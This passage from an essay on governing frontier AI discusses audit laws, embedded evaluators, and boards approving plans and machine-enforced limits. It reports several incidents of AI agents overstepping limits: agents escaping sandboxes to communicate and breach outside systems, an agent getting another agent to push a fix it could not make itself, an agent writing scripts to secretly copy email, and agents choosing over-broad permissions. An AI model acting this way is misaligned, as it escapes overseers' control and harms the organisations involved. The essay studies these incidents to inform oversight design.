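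The Illinois law addresses several of the failures that principal–agent theory predicts. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, reports that the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses its auditor and pays the fee.

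The audit mainly examines whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer decides what to redact from the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, and even the state authorities receive the redacted version. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for the state to see the full report.

New York had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Members of Congress have published a discussion draft of a bill that would have the federal government license auditing organisations, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

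Under the 2025 version of California's AB 1405, auditors enrol in a state registry and disclose their procedures in enough detail for outsiders to judge those procedures, according to a California Legislature analysis. They may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report. Such a registry would help non-experts check an auditor's method, but it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

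At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to set up internal controls and an internal team to test them, use an external auditor or evaluator, and form an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from both the team and the auditor, so it resembles the oversight body with delegates described above. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing.

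On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started with METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings,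 but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If METR's six evaluators only read code, at 300 lines an hour, they would cover 72,000 lines a week. At their fastest, the copies of Claude that translated Bun wrote that much in under an hour. Reading code isn't METR's main task, but the evaluators will have to be just as selective with incident reports and training records.

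OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

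Researchers have criticised the limits on this access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

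Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but the limits on talking to employees and reading their messages are worrying. The decisive facts about MCAS were recorded inside Boeing and known to its employees, but they were missing from the documents that reached the right people at the FAA.

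Both companies also choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did. The evaluators have some reason to be honest because they have reputations to protect, but so had the auditors in Gujarat. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to be lenient, though OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

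### Authority without comprehension

Even if the delegates are reliable, board members who don't understand what they approve may have no real authority over it. On one view, a board that signs whatever its experts recommend contributes no judgement of its own, so the experts are really in charge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, relates this worry to the philosopher John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only if its basic terms can be justified to all reasonable citizens. People can't assess a justification they can't follow. Erpenbach adds that a board remains responsible for a decision after delegating it, however neatly it documents the delegation.

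The opposing view is that governments could never have met this standard. Legislators regulate nuclear power without being physicists, and judges choose between expert witnesses whose fields they never studied. Rost discusses a theory by the philosopher Joseph Raz that supports this view. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People therefore need to be able to judge the authority's record, but not its reasoning.

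Central banks are a good example. Few legislators could set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation is close to its target. They can also replace the bank's leaders, or question them with help from staff economists. These checks are fairly independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders or appoint new ones.

The comparison with legislatures and courts is persuasive where results are visible. Shoppers can see inflation in prices, but people may never notice a file that sends passwords to an outsider. Courts also hear opposing experts, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A board that relies on one auditor and can't measure what she misses doesn't have the same justification.

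Rost argues that publishing a system's reasoning, making it answer questions and imposing sanctions stop being independent checks when the system becomes far more capable than its overseers. All three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system for themselves, so they weaken together if the overseers lose that ability.

If three checks each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that a system is beyond everyone's understanding, and all three checks fail when it is, they will fail together at least 10% of the time, however good each one is otherwise.

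Rost discusses a hypothetical superintelligent system with a role in government and doesn't measure how quickly real checks weaken. Rost also suggests that several AI systems checking one another might help. Any member can test a code auditor by counting how many planted faults the auditor finds, but somebody has to invent those faults. If an AI system could hide harm in ways no person would think of, auditors might find every planted fault and still miss the real one. Refereed delegation should be less vulnerable to this problem, because a referee who repeats one disputed step doesn't need to understand the rest of the calculation.

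## Approving plans and limits instead of each action

An auditor still has to check each change the AI system makes. A board could avoid much of that work by approving a plan or a set of permissions in advance, then letting the system act freely within those limits.

The board could also set a budget for harm, much as website operators already do for downtime. A company that wants its site to work 99.9% of the time can allow about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so its programmers may release changes freely until failures have used up those 43 minutes. Such a budget works only for harm that people notice and can measure.

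### Do people check plans better?

Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user a whole plan before the agent acts. The user can edit it, approve it, and still step in later. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want to exercise judgement. Anthropic's figures seem to support this, since users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

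The gap doesn't prove that people check plans better, because they may reject plans for reasons other than harm. A user might prefer a different tool, or realise that she forgot to mention something. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Users reject 390 of the 1,000, so at least 389 of the rejected plans are harmless, and the rate would hardly change if users always approved the harmful one. A fair comparison would need planted harmful plans, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers.

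*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to such a test. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent's plan was flawed in three of the tasks. The researchers scored how well people's trust in a plan matched its quality, with 1 as a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for sound plans but only from 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed ones, as one would expect if people trusted nearly every plan. Participants who could edit the plans slightly improved the worst one, but they also lowered the average quality of the sound ones from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

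People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). They were mostly steering the work rather than catching harm, and an interruption can't undo an action that has already taken effect.

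### Six kinds of limit

A limit that a machine enforces doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when the agent acts. The most basic such limit is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. According to Clinton, Anthropic's agent for investigating incidents can only read logs from live systems, write new documents and post in company channels. It can write a fix but can't deploy it.

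A sandbox limits where an agent can act. Anthropic's programmers run their coding agents on remote virtual machines that can connect only to approved destinations. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the agent can't send the company's code to an arbitrary address. (Some products, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, add an AI reviewer for actions outside the sandbox.)

Spending and rate limits restrict how much an agent can do before somebody stops it:

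*Largest loss = actions allowed per hour × harm per action × hours until someone stops the agent*

If an agent may delete 100 records an hour and nobody notices a problem for a day, it can delete at most 2,400. Halving either the rate or the time it takes to notice would halve that loss. But an agent limited to one email a day could still send every password in a single email.

With *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few customers first. If a company with a million customers starts with 1% of them, a fault that affects one customer in 1,000 will affect about ten people instead of 1,000, and someone will probably report it. Clinton's team similarly limits new AI reviewers to posting comments for human approval until it trusts them. Staged release is much less effective against hidden code, which can stay inactive until everyone has the new version.

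*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that restoring files leaves a sent message in the recipient's inbox, and that a cancelled ticket may call for compensation instead of rollback. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and only 2 clearly described how to undo or repair such an action. A single researcher did the main classification, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish.

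Overseers can then save full review for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that used its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is typical, a board could read about one action in 125 and leave the rest to the other limits. But Claude judged each action in isolation, so the 0.8% does not count any series of actions that are each reversible but together do lasting damage.

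For each limit, the board needs to verify something once, when it adopts the limit, and something else has to remain true for as long as the agent runs:

| Limit | What to verify once | What must hold throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The task needs every permission on the list | Nobody adds permissions, and the agent can't use another agent's |
| Sandbox | Attempts to get out fail, including through shared services | Nobody opens a new route, and staff fix newly found weaknesses |
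| Spending and rate limits | The board can accept the largest possible loss | The count includes every copy of the agent |
| Staged release | The first customers use the system much as the others will | The version that spreads is the one they tried |
| Rollback | A complete restore works | Backups stay current and out of the agent's reach |
| Full review of irreversible steps | The list of such steps is complete | Every such step waits for the reviewers |

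### Sound plans with harmful steps

Even a good plan leaves many choices to the agent. In He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases (33%) where it had a plan of the highest quality. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. For one task, the plan correctly told the agent to select an itinerary, but the agent often picked one that didn't match the request. It got this task right 6% of the time when it ran alone and 23% when people could correct individual steps. Current agents would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

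They still make some that matter. Anthropic describes three actions by its own agents that auto mode stopped:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent was setting up read-only access to billing information and chose a role with full control of the whole account.
- In a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips.

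Any reasonable overseer would have approved a plan to upload the report or set up the billing access. The first case also suggests an easy improvement, which is to have every plan state what the agent should do if a step fails. If the step involves sending anything outside the company, the agent should usually stop and ask.

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want agents to check with the user at important decision points, such as a choice between two approaches. Otherwise, people can only accept or reject the finished work. But they acknowledge that developers don't yet have a principled way to find those points.

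Plans and progress reports can also leave out the step that matters most. Shi and DiFranzo warn that this may happen when a short summary covers many actions. For example, "Clean up inactive accounts" could accurately describe a job that permanently deletes the records of everyone who hasn't logged in for a year. The system that acted may also write the explanation, check the result and report how confident it is, so the same mistake can affect all the evidence.

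They recommend putting the checkpoint immediately before the consequential step and showing the exact change, the records it affects and any uncertainty. A member would then have to approve "permanently delete 14,212 customer records". The timing matters because a checkpoint that follows a payment comes too late to prevent it.

### Limits that failed in 2026

A board may approve a limit that doesn't exist in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious known case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, many without internet access, and meant most of the agents to work separately. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service, which the agents misused to exchange messages and get onto the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents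 that should have been isolated communicated this way, according to METR (2026). In July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI had several warnings before an alert on 19 July led it to discover what had happened. An agent had first reached the internet 54 days earlier, on 26 May. One team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May, but their significance wasn't clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways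 to communicate and get online. Anyone who had approved these tests on the understanding that the agents were isolated would have been relying on a false assumption for weeks.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment from an outside supplier had left a connection open. A spot check of 3,000 random runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six.

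The British government's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this test the model had internet access by design. A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted connection.

A manager at the security company Forescout writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that the technology enforced different boundaries from the ones in the instructions. An oversight body should therefore ask to see someone try to cross a boundary, because a written policy only shows where the boundary is supposed to be. Even such a test covers only the routes that someone thinks to try. Examining the model beforehand isn't enough either. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this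 severe.

Sandboxes are still useful despite these incidents. The escapes happened in tests of hacking ability, where developers had deliberately removed some safeguards, and six runs in 141,006 is a low rate. An agent that helps with spreadsheets has much less reason to look for a way out. But a low rate isn't enough if one escape can do irreversible harm, and a board would rely on the sandbox most when the agent is most capable of finding a gap.

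### Borrowing another agent's permissions

The incident-investigating agent at Anthropic, which asked another copy of Claude to push a fix, didn't have to break into anything, because it was allowed to post in company channels. A board that looked at the agent's three permissions would probably have found nothing to object to. The problem becomes visible only when one adds up what the agent can reach:

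*What an agent can bring about = its own permissions + the permissions of everyone it can persuade*

"Everyone" includes other AI agents as well as employees. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries must account for its access to other agents. He also thinks companies should define those boundaries by what an agent can access and do, and not rely on the model's instructions or on assumptions about its capabilities. Anthropic now lets its agents talk to one another routinely but logs their messages.

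A human review caught the change because the review requirement applied to the action, regardless of who asked for it. If the company had required review only for changes that the incident agent submitted, that agent would have avoided review by asking a second agent to make the change.

### One day's work for the board

The board of five could apply the every-member rule to the limits instead of the 500,000 lines. Suppose each member has one eight-hour day and reads 300 lines an hour. A reasonable day might look like this:

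- one hour on the plan, including what the agent does when a step fails;
- one hour on 300 lines of settings that list the permissions, approved destinations and spending limits;
- two hours on 600 lines of code that apply those settings;
- one hour watching staff try to get data out of the sandbox;
- one hour watching them restore the system from a backup;
- two hours on irreversible actions, which allows twelve at ten minutes each.

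Twelve may be too few. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.8% are irreversible, each member would have to check 80, which would take more than 13 hours. The board could shorten the list by removing the permissions that allow such actions, for example by blocking all outgoing email.

Some actions would still need a full check by every member:

- permanently deleting records that have no backup;
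- sending data or messages outside the company;
- adding a permission or an approved destination;
- letting the agent contact another agent;
- changing the limits, the monitoring or the backups themselves.

The limits also have to cover the finished program, because a sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict the code once the company runs it somewhere else. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them, but if an agent includes such a script in a larger change, the danger begins when someone else runs it.

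Limits on the running program might let the board contain the harmful file without finding it. If the program can connect only to listed addresses, the file can't send passwords to an unlisted one. If deleted customer records stay recoverable for 30 days, the company can restore them, provided somebody notices in time. A specification would state similar rules, but here a machine enforces them while the program runs, so nobody has to prove anything about the code.

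But limits can't stop harm that uses only the access the program needs. If the harmful file overcharged every customer by 1%, it would read the right records, contact the right bank and stay within any sensible rate limit. The board would have to find the overcharge another way, such as by comparing a sample of bills with the price list.

The members would also have to trust much that they had not verified. The 600 lines of code that apply the settings rely on an operating system and network equipment with millions more lines, and the sandbox test shows only that the staff failed to get out.

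### Board-approved limits on automated research

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* applies this approach to AI systems that do AI research. It describes a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, in which safety teams would write a plan for using automated researchers and submit it to the board. The plan would set red lines on how much authority people may hand over to AI systems and a hard limit on how much those systems may speed up the project's research.

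The second limit exists because people have to keep up with the research. The proposal warns that if automation made research 30 times as fast, oversight could take at least 30 times as many hours. A project with 20 fully occupied reviewers that could hire 40 more could therefore run at only about three times its original speed, unless each reviewer became faster. AI reviewers could allow a higher speed, but the quality of oversight would then depend on what they miss.

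A limit on speed is also hard to enforce, because nobody has a reliable measure of research progress. Lines of code would be a poor measure, as Anthropic's warning about its own figures suggests. It may be easier to limit the backlog, because people can count unreviewed work. For example, the automated researchers could be paused whenever more than a week's work is waiting for review. People would still have to make sure that reviewers didn't clear the backlog by approving everything.

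Under the proposal, the board would vote again whenever developers wanted to give a model access to more systems, data or computing power. The developers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe, and win a supermajority. A simple majority could settle decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test. This puts more scrutiny where mistakes are permanent, but a supermajority rule can still let most harmful proposals through. If five members each independently catch 13.6% of harmful proposals, requiring four votes in favour would block 14% of them, compared with 52% if any one member could block a proposal.

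The proposal also makes it easier to stop than to continue. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run at once, while longer pauses would require approval from increasingly senior staff. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to its evaluations, and someone had judged the alert of 27 June serious enough, the tests would have stopped while the company investigated. A false alarm might waste a few hours of computing. The checkpoints could cause longer delays, because researchers may not yet know how to write a convincing safety case for a much more advanced system, in which case the project would have to wait.
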